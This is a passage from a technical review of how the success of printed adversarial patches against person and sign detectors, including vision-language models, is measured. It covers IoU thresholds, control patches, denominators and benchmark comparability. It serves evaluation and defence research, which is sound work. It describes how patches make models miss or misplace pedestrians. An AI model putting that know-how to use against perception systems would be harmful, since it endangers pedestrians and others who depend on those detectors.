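Suppose a car estimates distance from the height of the box, and a pedestrian 10 meters away should have a box 170 pixels tall. If the patch shrinks the box to 85 pixels, the car places the pedestrian 20 meters away. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 meters to stop, so it would brake too late even though the detector found the pedestrian. A robot arm that reaches for the center of a box has even less room for error.

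Liang and colleagues therefore keep the threshold at 0.5 and divide the failures by what the model returned:

- Omission: the model returns no valid box.
- Substitution: the model returns a box that matches the patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5 between the box and the patch.
- Displacement: the model returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

Every failure falls into exactly one group, so the three shares add up to the total failure rate, apart from rounding. The table gives the split for five of the eleven models, on images where the model found the person behind a gray square.

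| Model | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO11s (closed-set detector) | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Grounding DINO Base (open-vocabulary detector) | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language model) | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language model) | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B (vision-language model) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 9.1% |

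The output format explains much of the pattern. InternVL3-2B begins its answer with a special marker that signals a box, and the patch can make that marker unlikely, so the model outputs no box. Qwen3-VL-2B and LFM2.5-VL-3B write coordinates as ordinary text and produce a box whatever the image shows, so the patch can only move it.

The split also changed on 999 street images from Waymo's self-driving cars, which the researchers did not use to optimize the patches. InternVL3-2B's total failure rate fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, but displacement rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. The patch was weaker by total failure rate but much more harmful by the number of wrong boxes. Only 305 of the 999 images counted for this model, because it rarely found the pedestrian even behind the gray square.

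Liang and colleagues consider substitution the worst of the three because the software then follows an object that the attacker carries. They argue that software can detect a missing box but not a wrong one. This holds when a robot has been told to find a person who is known to be there. But a car's detector also returns an empty output on every empty street, so the car can't detect the omission unless it was already tracking the pedestrian or another sensor detects them.

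Substitution is also the case the loose rules handle worst. The patch in this study is a square with half the width of a standing person's box. On a person whose box is 100 by 200 pixels, it measures 50 by 50 pixels, so a box drawn exactly around the patch has an IoU of 2,500 / 20,000 = 0.125 with the person. Both an IoU threshold of 0.1 and PASR would count that box as finding the person. For a slimmer person with a 100 by 300 pixel box, the IoU would be 0.083, and the same mistake would count as a miss at 0.1. The difference may not matter for a car that stops for anything in the road, but a success rate at 0.1 would change with the wearer's build and posture.

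### What happens at 0.9

To see how much the overlap rule matters, Liang and colleagues raised the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Model | Failures at IoU 0.5 | Failures at IoU 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 62.8% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 95.6% |

Under a stricter overlap threshold, Qwen3-VL-2B went from being one of the more robust models to having the highest failure rate in the study, although it returned a box every time. The failure rates of InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B changed little because most of their failures are missing boxes, which count as failures at any threshold.

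If a person's box is 100 pixels wide, shifting it six pixels to the side lowers the IoU below 0.9. Few uses of a person detector need that precision, so the 95.6% at 0.9 mostly reflects how tightly the model draws its boxes.

The IoU threshold also changes which images are counted. The study's formula counts an image only if the model's box reaches the threshold when a gray square replaces the patch. At 0.9, only images where the box happened to fit almost perfectly remain. Some of those boxes were probably just above 0.9, and any change to the picture could move them below it. Scoring a second harmless pattern, such as a checkerboard, on the same images would show how much of the 95.6% is due to the attack.

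The result still shows that the overlap threshold can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3-VL-2B looks far more robust than InternVL3-2B at a threshold of 0.5, but far less robust at 0.9. Someone choosing between them should first decide how accurate the box has to be for the job.

### Fake objects and the reverse effect

For an appearing attack, the tester usually compares the detector's boxes with the patch, because the patch is where the fake object should be. A stricter overlap rule rejects some of the fake detections and makes the attack look weaker. An IoU threshold of 0.1 makes it easy for an appearing attack to count as a success, but hard for a hiding attack.

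*APRICOT* contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches, taken by 20 volunteers in public places. It counts a patch as successful in a photograph if the detector returns at least one box that is above the confidence threshold and overlaps the patch with an IoU of at least 0.10. A targeted success also requires the box to have the label that the patch was designed to produce, such as "apple" or "person".

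The researchers set the minimum overlap so low because a patch sometimes triggers many small boxes in its area, and they wanted to count these as a real threat. Raising the minimum to 0.50 reduced the success rates only slightly, since most of the small boxes came with a larger one. Testing both thresholds makes the results more trustworthy than using only one would.

A low minimum IoU also lets in boxes that are far too large. A box around a whole bench with a patch on it can reach an IoU of 0.10 if it is no more than ten times the size of the patch's own box. *APRICOT* has no annotations for ordinary objects, so the researchers could not check whether there was a real bench. They discard any box more than twice the size of the patch's. A minimum IoU of 0.5 would make this rule unnecessary, because a box that large can't reach it.

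The effect reverses again, and a stricter rule makes the attack look stronger, if testers define a fake object as any box that fails to match a real one, as Feng and colleagues did when they counted false boxes per image. In the ten-frame example, the three misplaced boxes count as false detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5, giving a rate of 30%, but as correct detections at 0.1, giving a rate of zero. A paper on appearing attacks therefore has to state both the threshold's value and which object it applies to.

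A detection's location on the patch can't prove that the optimized pattern caused it. Across all the *APRICOT* photographs, Faster R-CNN returned some box on the patch in 38% and the intended label in 11%. Many of the other labels fit the patch's shape. The detector often labeled square patches as televisions, books or kites, and round ones as umbrellas or frisbees. It might label a brightly colored square of cardboard as a kite even without any optimization.

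## Which cases are counted: denominators, clean failures and control patches

Detectors miss people and detect objects that aren't there even without an attack. A success rate that includes those errors overstates the attack's effect, and researchers correct for them in different ways.

With a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU threshold of 0.1, the detector in the ten-frame example misses the pedestrian in frames 1, 2 and 10 when the patch is present. With the blank sheet, it misses frames 1 and 2. A paper could report any of three figures from these two runs:

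Raw rate = (cases missed with the patch) / (all cases) = 3/10 = 30%

Gain over control = (raw rate) − (share of cases missed in the control run) = 30% − 20% = 10 points

Conditional rate = (cases found in the control run but missed with the patch) / (cases found in the control run) = 1/8 = 12.5%

All three measures are defensible. The raw rate is how often the detector misses the pedestrian, whatever the cause, which is what matters for the pedestrian's safety. The gain is the number of extra misses per frame, which suits an operator who already knows how often the system fails. The conditional rate estimates the chance that the patch hides someone the detector would otherwise have found. The RP2 road-sign tests give a conditional rate because they left out views where the classifier misread the clean sign.

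### When the three rates diverge

If the detector finds everyone in the control run, the three rates are equal. They differ most when the control run already has many misses. Suppose the detector misses the person in 60% of frames in the control run and 90% with the patch, including all of the original 60%. The raw rate is 90%, the gain is 30 points out of a possible 40, and the conditional rate is 30/40 = 75%.

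This ceiling can change where a patch seems to work best. The table splits the ten-frame example into halves, with both thresholds at 0.5.

| Frames | Missed, patch | Missed, blank sheet | Raw rate | Gain | Conditional rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 (far) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 60 points | 100% |
| 6 to 10 (near) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80% | 80 points | 80% |

The patch is stronger at close range when measured by the gain, but stronger far away when measured by the other two rates. In the far half, there were only three detections to prevent, and the patch prevented all of them.

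For classifiers, the conditional rate is usually one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare ways of training classifiers to resist small pixel changes. Its tests are digital and use CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, but the same arithmetic applies to printed patches. The table shows three of the training methods the paper compares, on the same type of network. The raw rate and the gain are calculated from its accuracy figures.

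| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Raw rate | Gain | Conditional rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 80.2% | 64.7% | 35.3% | 15.5 points | 19.3% |
| JITTER | 72.1% | 60.4% | 39.6% | 11.8 points | 16.3% |
| VNIFGSM | 62.2% | 49.2% | 50.8% | 13.0 points | 20.9% |

The three methods rank differently under each rate. TRADES is the most robust by the raw rate, the least robust by the gain, and in the middle by the conditional rate. JITTER has the best conditional rate, although its classifier gets fewer images right than the TRADES classifier both before and under attack. VNIFGSM has a smaller gain than TRADES mainly because its classifier got fewer images right before the attack, so fewer could become errors.

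Computing the success rate as one minus the ratio of attacked to clean accuracy is exact only if the attack never corrects a mistake. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an image as correct under attack only if it was also correct before. With printed patches, the clean and attacked photographs differ slightly, so some errors will disappear by chance. Suppose a classifier reads 80 of 100 clean signs correctly and 40 of the stickered ones, but 5 of those 40 are signs it had misread when clean. The shortcut gives 1 − 40/80 = 50%. Only 35 of the 80 signs were still read correctly under attack, so the true conditional rate is 45/80 = 56%.

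Unlike the gain, the conditional rate can be well above zero for a patch that does nothing. Suppose a detector misses a person at random in 20% of frames, whatever the person is carrying. A tester films two runs with identical blank sheets and calls the second sheet a "patch". The gain is about zero. But among the frames in which the detector found the person in the first run, it misses about 20% in the second, so the conditional rate is about 20%. A conditional rate therefore needs its own control, such as the same calculation for a second harmless patch.

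Physical videos are harder to compare because the frames of two separate drives don't line up. Cao and colleagues tested a printed patch on a pedestrian's chest, then did a control run with blank paper, keeping the car, phone, person, road and time of day the same. In the control run, the detector's confidence in the person stayed above 0.9. They acknowledge that they could not fully control the background, the light or the exact positions. A tester can still compare the two runs within each range of distance, or photograph both versions from marked positions, as Eykholt and colleagues did with their signs.

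### Mistakes that were already there

Whether an existing mistake counts as a success depends on how a paper defines an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* lists three definitions from earlier work:

- Prediction change: the model's label for the altered image differs from its label for the original image.
- Corrupted instance: the model's label for the altered image differs from the true label of the original image.
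- Error region: the model's label for the altered image differs from the true label of the altered image.

Suppose a classifier reads a clean stop sign as "yield" and still reads it as "yield" after someone adds stickers. This counts as a success under the corrupted-instance definition because the label is wrong, but as a failure under the prediction-change definition because the label stayed the same. If the stickers instead make the classifier correctly read "stop", that is a success under the prediction-change definition. The two definitions always agree when the classifier reads the clean image correctly, which is one reason to leave out clean images that it misreads.

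The error-region definition matters when the alteration changes what the object is. If a poster of a speed limit sign covers the whole stop sign, a classifier that outputs "speed limit" is correct about the object now in view. The paper notes that the three definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes to the image are small, but a patch that covers a fifth of an object is not a small change.

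### What a harmless patch does

Detectors would miss some objects even if the patch were a plain piece of cardboard. Cao and colleagues pasted random-noise squares onto people in eight image collections and measured a PASR of 16.4% to 23.1%, depending on the detector, and an ordinary success rate per person of 12.1% to 19.6%.

These baselines are large compared with the results of some published attacks. Against YOLOv4, the patch of Thys and colleagues had a PASR of 19.5%, and noise did almost as well at 18.2%. The strongest patch in that comparison, from Cao and colleagues themselves, reached 31.2%, less than twice the rate for noise. All of these patches except the noise were optimized on YOLOv2, which the attackers could use freely. On YOLOv2, the gap was much wider, with 71.3% for the patch of Cao and colleagues and 16.4% for noise.

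Noise is not a neutral control, since a busy pattern might distract a detector in ways that a plain surface would not. A single shade of gray may stand out on dark clothes and blend into light ones. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses 11 shades. In one of its baselines, even the plain gray squares lowered average precision from 59% to 52%.

*InfraPatch* (2026) separates the causes further in digital attacks on vision-language models that work on infrared images. Its controls include a patch of random gray values and an unoptimized patch in the center of the image, both with the same area as the optimized patch. Another control optimizes the pattern but places it at random. If the optimized patch beats the first two controls, its pattern or placement matters, and comparing it with the randomly placed version helps show which.

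The control also has to share the conditions of the attack. Woo and Lee tested patches that hide cars in images taken from above, with and without simulated weather. Without any patch, the weather alone lowered the detector's mAP from 56.22% to 34.15%. With both patches and weather, mAP was between 6.38% and 13.50%. Comparing the 6.38% with the fair-weather 56.22% would attribute to the patch about 22 points of the drop that the fog and rain caused. Woo and Lee found that their control patches generally did less damage than the optimized ones, and concluded that covering part of the car does not explain most of the drop.

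### Counting only people found behind a gray square

Liang and colleagues build the control into the denominator. The failure rates given earlier for their patches are all conditional attack success rates (cASR):

cASR = (images where the model finds the person behind a gray square but not behind the adversarial patch) / (images where the model finds the person behind the gray square)

They reject the raw rate because it includes failures that the gray square causes on its own. They rightly reject subtraction too, because the ceiling described above may make it underestimate the attack when the gray square causes many failures.

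They add that the gray square harms the most precise models most, because tight boxes lose overlap when something covers the middle of the body. A raw rate would then penalize models for being precise. I'm less convinced that this holds in general, since a box that starts at an IoU of 0.95 can shrink much further than one that starts at 0.6 before it falls below a threshold of 0.5.

The results on Waymo's street images don't fit it well either. MiniCPM-V 4.6, one of the least accurate models, found the pedestrian in about 510 of the 999 images with no patch but in only 366 with the gray square.

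The gray square had the opposite effect on InternVL3-2B, which found the pedestrian in about 276 images with no patch and in 305 with the square. The square therefore helped the model in at least 29 images, perhaps by making a small figure easier to pick out. Because a gray square can help detection as well as obstruct it, a study that uses one should also report results with no patch.

A printed patch hides part of the body whatever is on it, which helps a real attacker. The gray control removes this effect, so the cASR is the better measure of whether the optimized pattern works. A security manager who wants to know how many people carrying such a patch would get past a camera needs the raw rate.

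### Gain under each viewing condition

Yuan and Zhang use subtraction in AdvScene, but within groups of similar views instead of over a whole test. For a group of views B, such as one range of distances and angles, the attack gain is:

AG(B) = (share of images in B where the model fails with the patch) − (share of images in B where it fails without the patch)

They photograph a real scene from many sides, build a 3D model of it, insert the patch, and render the same views with and without it, so the frames line up. For each scene, they vary nine camera settings, such as distance, height and zoom, one at a time. Each setting takes 91 values with three noise variants, which makes 2,457 views per scene. The tests cover 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs.

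In Yuan and Zhang's hiding attacks on two detectors, the gain was concentrated around the view they had designed the patch for, and it fell as the camera moved away from that view. In the street scenes it fell faster and unevenly. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way makes the view of the sign more oblique and moving it the other way does not. They plot the gain as curves and give no overall figure.

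They don't subtract a baseline in their main targeted tests, where a clean image would rarely get the attacker's label by accident. The clean rate is still worth measuring. In a separate test, they moved a targeted patch to a different scene with the same kind of object, and its success rate fell close to the rate for images with no patch.

The rendered views are a good but imperfect substitute for photographs. The overall success rate was 45% in photographs of the printed patches and 46% in matching renders. For nearly head-on views from more than 3 meters, however, it was 24.7% in photographs and 42.2% in renders, so Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on near and medium distances. The gain in each group is also limited by the ceiling, so a dip in a curve may mean that the patch stopped working or that the detector was already failing without it. Plotting the clean failure rate next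 to the gain would show which.

### One image, four people

Suppose an image shows four people, each wearing a patch, and the detector misses one of them. The success rate depends on what counts as one case.

| What counts as a success | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Each person missed, out of all people | 1/4 = 25% |
| An image in which at least one person is missed | 1/1 = 100% |
| An image in which everyone is missed | 0/1 = 0% |

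PASR counts an image as a success if the detector misses at least one person, which suits a car's detector. Requiring the detector to miss everyone suits a group of intruders, since detecting any one of them would set off the alarm. Counting people rather than images is the natural choice for judging the patch itself, because the result does not depend directly on how crowded the images are.

A control patch needs the same counting rule as the attack. The chance that the detector misses at least one person rises with the number of people in the image, so comparing an attack's rate per image with a plain square's rate per person would make the attack look more effective than it is.

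The rate also depends on whether it counts everyone or only the people wearing the patch. If only one of the four people wears it and the detector misses only that person, the rate is 25% of people but 100% of wearers. The averaging method can also change the rate. Suppose one image shows a single person, whom the detector misses, and another shows nine people, all detected. Pooling all ten people gives 1/10 = 10%, while averaging the two images' rates gives (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

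### When a weaker model looks more robust

Researchers often drop images before computing any rate. Cao and colleagues kept only images in which YOLOv3 found at least one person, and dropped those in which the detector under test found nobody. Liang and colleagues started with 4,662 Waymo images, kept 1,014 that showed one person, and removed night scenes and images with unlabeled extra people, which left 999. These choices are reasonable for isolating the effect of a patch, but the results provide little evidence about the dark or crowded scenes in which detectors perform worst.

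Excluding the images that a model gets wrong without a patch may make a weak model look more robust. Suppose 50 of 100 photographs are easy and 50 are hard. Model A finds the person in all 100, and model B only in the 50 easy ones. For both models, a patch hides 10% of the people found in easy photographs and 60% of those found in hard ones. The attack success rate is then 35% against A and 10% against B, although A still finds 65 people with the patch present and B finds only 45.

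| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People found without the patch | 100 | 50 |
| People found with the patch | 65 | 45 |
| Conditional rate, each model's own images | 35% | 10% |
| Conditional rate, the 50 images both handle | 10% | 10% |
| Raw rate, all 100 images | 35% | 55% |

Model B looks much more robust by its own conditional rate, but it finds fewer people under attack and is no more resistant on the images that both models handle. The objection that each model has its own denominator is therefore correct for comparisons between models, but it doesn't apply to comparisons of several patches on one model, because the set of images stays the same.

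The same effect may explain part of the Waymo results. MiniCPM-V 4.6 looks more robust than PaliGemma 2-3B because its cASR was 9.6% rather than 15.4%, but its rate covers only the 366 images in its control set. It found the person in 331 of those under attack. At a cASR of 15.4%, PaliGemma would find the person in more than 331 attacked images if its control set had more than 391 images, and it found the person in about 866 images without a patch.

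The denominator explains only part of MiniCPM's low rate. Liang and colleagues point to one group of test images, which show people in printed shirts, where every model found the person at least 95% of the time with no patch added. The models' denominators should be nearly the same for this group, unless the gray square caused many failures. MiniCPM failed on 2.5% of its control set, while InternVL3-2B and YOLO11s failed on all of theirs. The group has only 41 images, but differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

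Scoring every system on a common set of images removes the objection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a subset, generally of 500 samples, that every compared system gets right before the attack. But the weakest system limits which images remain. On the Waymo images, a common set for all eleven models could contain at most 305 of the 999, and probably the easiest ones. Adding another weak model would shrink the set further and change every other model's score.

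Reporting the denominator lets readers judge how reliable a conditional rate is. *InfraPatch* gives the number of valid cases and successes with every rate, along with a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion. For InternVL3-2B's 108 failures in 305 Waymo images, that interval runs from 30% to 41%. For the ten-frame example, with one miss in eight counted frames, it runs from 2% to 47%, even on the generous assumption that the frames are independent.

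## Whether published success rates can be compared

Different measures give the same attack different scores, but they might still rank attacks in the same order. If they did, a reader could trust a claim that a new patch beats an older one, whatever measure the paper used. In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues ran 14 optimized patches and one random-noise patch through eight detectors. They scored the output by mAP, the ordinary success rate per person, and PASR, which counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them.

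### Same boxes, different winners

T-SEA, the patch by Huang and colleagues, changes rank the most. Against Faster R-CNN, it ranks second of the 14 by mAP, fifth by the ordinary success rate and last by PASR, barely ahead of random noise.

The table compares pairs of patches. Each cell gives the first patch's score, then the second's. A lower mAP means a stronger attack. CAP is a patch designed to work with different cameras, and P3A is the patch Cao and colleagues developed.

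| Patches | Detector | mAP | Ordinary success rate | PASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-SEA / adversarial T-shirt | Faster R-CNN | 53.4% / 62.9% | 32.4% / 36.5% | 26.0% / 44.9% |
| T-SEA / CAP | YOLOv3 | 32.2% / 54.6% | 52.3% / 43.2% | 36.2% / 46.6% |
| Adversarial T-shirt / patch of Thys and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 62.9% / 74.7% | 36.5% / 24.4% | 44.9% / 31.6% |
| P3A / T-SEA | YOLOv3 | 16.5% / 32.2% | 67.4% / 52.3% | 50.2% / 36.2% |

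In the top two rows, the winner depends on the measure. T-SEA beats the T-shirt pattern only on mAP, and it beats CAP on every measure except PASR. In the bottom two rows, the first patch wins on all three measures, as it does against each of the other seven detectors.

Against Faster R-CNN, mAP and PASR rank 22 of the 91 pairs among the 14 patches differently. T-SEA is in 12 of those pairs. In the other ten, the two patches are less than five points apart by either measure. So for most patches, the choice of measure mainly changes the scale, but it changes the order when one patch makes the detector fail in a different way from the rest. T-SEA appears to leave many people with a badly placed box, which counts as a miss under mAP but not under PASR.

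These comparisons have two weaknesses. Cao and colleagues had only YOLOv5-optimized versions of CAP and one other patch, FDA, while the other 12 patches were optimized on YOLOv2, so the row with CAP compares two training models as well as two methods. Cao and colleagues also rebuilt some attacks from the papers' descriptions when they couldn't get the originals, and a rebuilt attack may be weaker. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found large differences between implementations of the same digital attack on classifiers. They score an attack by how close it comes to the best result any tested attack achieved. APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

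A cleaner comparison uses only T-SEA and P3A, both optimized on the same detector with the same training photographs. Cao and colleagues made this comparison with eight different training detectors and tested each pair of patches on two collections of everyday photographs. In 6 of these 16 comparisons, the patch that lowered mAP more had the lower PASR. With YOLOv5 as the training detector and INRIA as the test images, P3A lowered mAP to 34.2% and T-SEA only to 55.7%, but T-SEA had the higher PASR, 28.4% against 21.7%.

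On seven collections of driving images, all three measures agreed in all 56 comparisons of the same two patches. One possible reason is that people fill more of the frame in everyday photographs, so a leftover box is more likely to touch someone and spoil the PASR.

### Average precision on screen, success rate in print

Of the nine earlier methods that Cao and colleagues list, three were evaluated by mAP in digital tests and by success rate with printed patches. Because these are different measures, a reader can't compare them directly to see how much less effective the attack became when the patch was printed.

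In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimized a clothing texture against three versions of Faster R-CNN together and tested it against nine defenses. The digital test measured AP on rendered people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For the physical test, two actors turned in circles in the printed clothes, and the researchers counted an image as a success if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the wearer by more than 0.5.

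The table lists the five defenses that did best in the physical test. A good defense has a high AP and a low attack success rate.

| Defense | Digital AP | Physical success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (training on attacked images) | 11.1% | 64.8% |
| IDBD (filters out suspicious image regions) | 0.8% | 69.5% |
| UDF (adds a protective frame to the image) | 1.7% | 81.3% |
| LGS (smooths regions with abrupt color changes) | 1.2% | 82.8% |
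| Jedi (finds and paints over suspected patches) | 17.2% | 87.5% |

Jedi ranks first among the nine defenses in the digital test but fifth in the physical one. IDBD ranks second in the physical test despite appearing ineffective in the digital one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Jedi's good digital result depends on the unrealistic rendering.

That may be right, but the measure also changed, from AP in the digital tests to success rate in the physical ones. AP includes low-confidence boxes, while the physical success rate ignores any box with a confidence of 0.5 or lower. If Jedi mostly left the wearer with a well-placed box at a confidence of 0.3, the same images could give both a fairly high AP and a high attack success rate. Either a digital success rate or a physical AP would distinguish the two explanations. The team had already drawn ground-truth boxes on the physical frames by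 hand, so it could have calculated both.

The ranking is also less certain than it looks. All the physical rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was measured on 128 frames. If so, Jedi did worse than LGS by only six frames.

### Old attacks under one rule

Some researchers have re-tested published attacks under the same rule. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) digitally adds patches to photographs of 14,651 real road signs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. It reports the share of signs missed or mislabeled, a conditional success rate (the share of signs detected without the patch that are not detected with it), and mAP, which is included because the other two depend on the confidence and IoU thresholds.

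In a version of the benchmark that groups the signs into 11 shapes and sizes, a 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of signs, depending on the detector. Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images. But two 10-by-20-inch patches used together succeeded on 82% to 86% of the same signs. They note that this is close to the size used in the early stop-sign attacks, which helps explain the high rates in those papers.

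In the main version of the benchmark, with 100 sign classes, the choice of measure changes which detector looks most robust to the two large patches.

| Detector | Signs missed, no patch | Signs missed, large patches | mAP, no patch | mAP, large patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% | 18.2% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 72.8% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 62.8% | 68.2% | 39.5% |

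Faster R-CNN misses the fewest signs under attack but also has the lowest mAP, so a buyer's choice between it and DINO would depend on which measure they used.

In the same study, changing the images changed the success rate even though the measure stayed fixed. Hingun and colleagues also placed a single clean drawing of each sign on random backgrounds, as earlier papers had done, and designed and tested patches on these drawings. Against Faster R-CNN, the small patch had a conditional success rate of 73.1% on the drawings and 39.2% on the photographed signs.

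In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator so that every attack faced the same weather, distances and camera angles. They tested 23 published attacks and 48 detectors. Their main measure is mean average recall (mAR), based on the share of real objects that the detector finds. They argue that recall is a more direct measure than mean average precision (mAP) of the errors an attacker wants to cause.

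Most attacks on person detectors had success rates below 20% in the simulator. Some rates were negative because the detector found people more often with the pattern than without it. Success rates for attacks on vehicle detectors ranged from under 20% to over 70%. Many of these figures are lower than those in the original papers. Several attacks became more effective when Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night scenes and long distances, so test conditions explain at least part of the difference.

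Both benchmarks report an "attack success rate" but calculate it differently. Lian and colleagues use the relative drop in recall or mAP. The relative drop in recall is lower than REAP's conditional rate whenever the detector finds some objects only when the patch is present.

The PADetBench paper also describes the 0.5 in its main measure, mAR50, as a confidence threshold, although the number in such names normally refers to IoU. In the ten-frame example, if 0.5 is only the IoU threshold and boxes count at any confidence, recall is 60% with the patch and 100% with the blank sheet, a relative drop of 40%. If 0.5 is also the confidence threshold, recall is 10% with the patch and 80% with the blank sheet, a relative drop of 87.5%.

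### What to check before comparing two rates

Recent surveys agree that readers can't rank attacks from the papers alone. Nguyen and colleagues note that papers differ in the detectors, images and measures they use, the classes they attack and the number of times the attacker may query the model. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) call a comparison of existing methods "almost impossible". One paper they reviewed counts a success when a box with the attacker's label has an IoU above 0.3. Another requires an IoU above 0.5 for a correct detection and sets a different confidence threshold for each detector.

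A reader who wants to compare two rates for printed attacks needs at least this information about both:

- The effect that counted as a success, and whether one case is a frame, a person, an image or a whole approach.
- The detector, its version, and whether the attacker optimized the patch on that same model.
- The confidence and IoU thresholds. For AP, the minimum confidence, the source of the ground truth and the way of calculating the area are also necessary.
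- The cases left out, and the result of a control run.
- The size of the patch. Zhang and colleagues found that a defense called FNC helped Faster R-CNN against ordinary patches, but made no significant difference once the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker had optimized it against the defense.
- The distances and angles. Against all nine defenses, the adversarial clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames when the wearer faced the camera, although the average over all angles was as low as 65%.

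If two papers differ on one of these points, a reader may still be able to convert one figure into the other.

### Which figures give which

The table lists what a reader can work out from each kind of published result.

| Published result | What a reader can calculate | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hiding rate, with its thresholds | Recall at those thresholds | The rate at other thresholds, AP |
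| Hiding rates for the patch and a control | The gain, and a range for the conditional rate | The exact conditional rate |
| Recall-confidence curve | The hiding rate at any confidence threshold, mASR | False boxes, AP, results at other IoU thresholds |
| Precision-recall curve | AP, by either way of calculating the area | The hiding rate at a given confidence threshold |
| AP alone | No other measure | The hiding rate at any threshold |
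| Frame-level rates by distance | The average for another mix of distances, SysHA | The longest undetected stretch |
| Every box in frame order, with ground truth | All of the above, PASR, the longest undetected stretch | Results for another detector |

A hiding rate measured at one confidence threshold limits the possible rates at other thresholds but does not determine them. In the ten-frame example, the rate is 90% at a threshold of 0.5, which implies only that it is at most 90% at 0.25. The recall-confidence curve would show that the rate at 0.25 is 60%.

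Cinà and colleagues make a similar point about digital attacks on classifiers. An attack that does well at one limit on pixel change may do badly at another, so they prefer a curve covering all limits. They add that the area under this curve depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, so it isn't a fair way to compare models with different initial accuracies.

Two hiding rates, one for the patch and one for the control, limit the conditional rate to a range:

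Lowest conditional rate = (patch rate − control rate) / (1 − control rate)

Highest conditional rate = (patch rate) / (1 − control rate), or 100% if that is smaller

The conditional success rate is lowest if the detector misses every object with the patch that it also missed in the control run, and highest if it finds all of those objects with the patch present. For the small patch against Faster R-CNN in the 11-class version of REAP, the detector missed 50.5% of signs with the patch and 20.2% without it, so the conditional rate should fall between 38.0% and 63.3%. The published rate is 39.2%, near the bottom of that range, which suggests that few signs became easier to detect with a patch. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark averages the rates over sign classes.

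### One measure, several measures or the raw boxes

Some researchers want everyone to report the same measure. Their best argument is that progress is hard to see when the designers of each new patch can choose a measure on which it beats the older ones. Weaknesses then appear only when someone re-tests all the patches, as with the low success rates against person detectors in PADetBench. A shared measure also makes it harder for researchers to pick the most flattering measure after seeing their results.

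Proposals for a common measure differ. Lian and colleagues recommend mAR, which ignores false boxes and so misses much of the effect of an appearing attack. Cao and colleagues recommend PASR, which depends on how many people are in each image. Winter and colleagues propose three numbers for digital attacks that don't use patches: mAP, the AP after merging all classes into one (AP_loc), and the share of real objects found with the correct label (CSR). If an attack relabels every stop sign "umbrella" but leaves the boxes in place, AP_loc stays high and CSR drops. CSR's formula divides by all real objects, so hiding a sign lowers CSR as much as mislabeling it, and both AP_loc and CSR are needed to tell which happened. Winter and colleagues nevertheless describe CSR as independent of localization failures.

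Others would choose the measure to suit the purpose. A loose box may be enough for a guard watching a monitor, but a car has to detect a pedestrian in time to brake, and an engineer repairing a detector needs frame-level rates by distance. Cao and colleagues defend PASR in this way, as a measure for pedestrian safety. No single measure can serve all of these users, but a paper that states every setting lets readers judge whether the result applies to them.

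The weakness of this approach is that a researcher can usually find a purpose that suits the result. P3A, for instance, has a training objective designed to do well on PASR. Cao and colleagues reduce the problem by also publishing mAP and the ordinary success rate, including in the cases where P3A does worse. Disclosing all the settings doesn't help a reader who needs a different threshold, because the success rate at 0.25 can't be calculated from the rate at 0.5.

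Releasing the raw detections would solve that problem. For each frame, researchers would publish every box with its position, class and confidence, along with the ground truth and the same data for the control run. Anyone could then apply their own thresholds, count images or people, or calculate PASR for patches made before the measure existed. A file covering 128 frames, with up to 300 boxes per frame and six numbers per box, would hold at most about 230,000 numbers, or a couple of megabytes of text. The boxes also don't show anyone's face, which makes them easier to publish than video.

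A released file of detections has to include low-confidence boxes, because readers can't recover boxes that the researchers discarded for scoring below 0.5. To find out how a newer detector would respond, readers also need the images. Production cars display only the signs they recognize, so tests on them produce no boxes to release.

Even if a reader uses raw detections to score two attacks by the same rule, the test conditions may differ. If one team filmed its shirt at 3 meters indoors and another filmed its patch at 10 meters in the evening, the reader still wouldn't know which would work better in the same street. Finding out takes a shared test, such as a benchmark or a side-by-side filming session.
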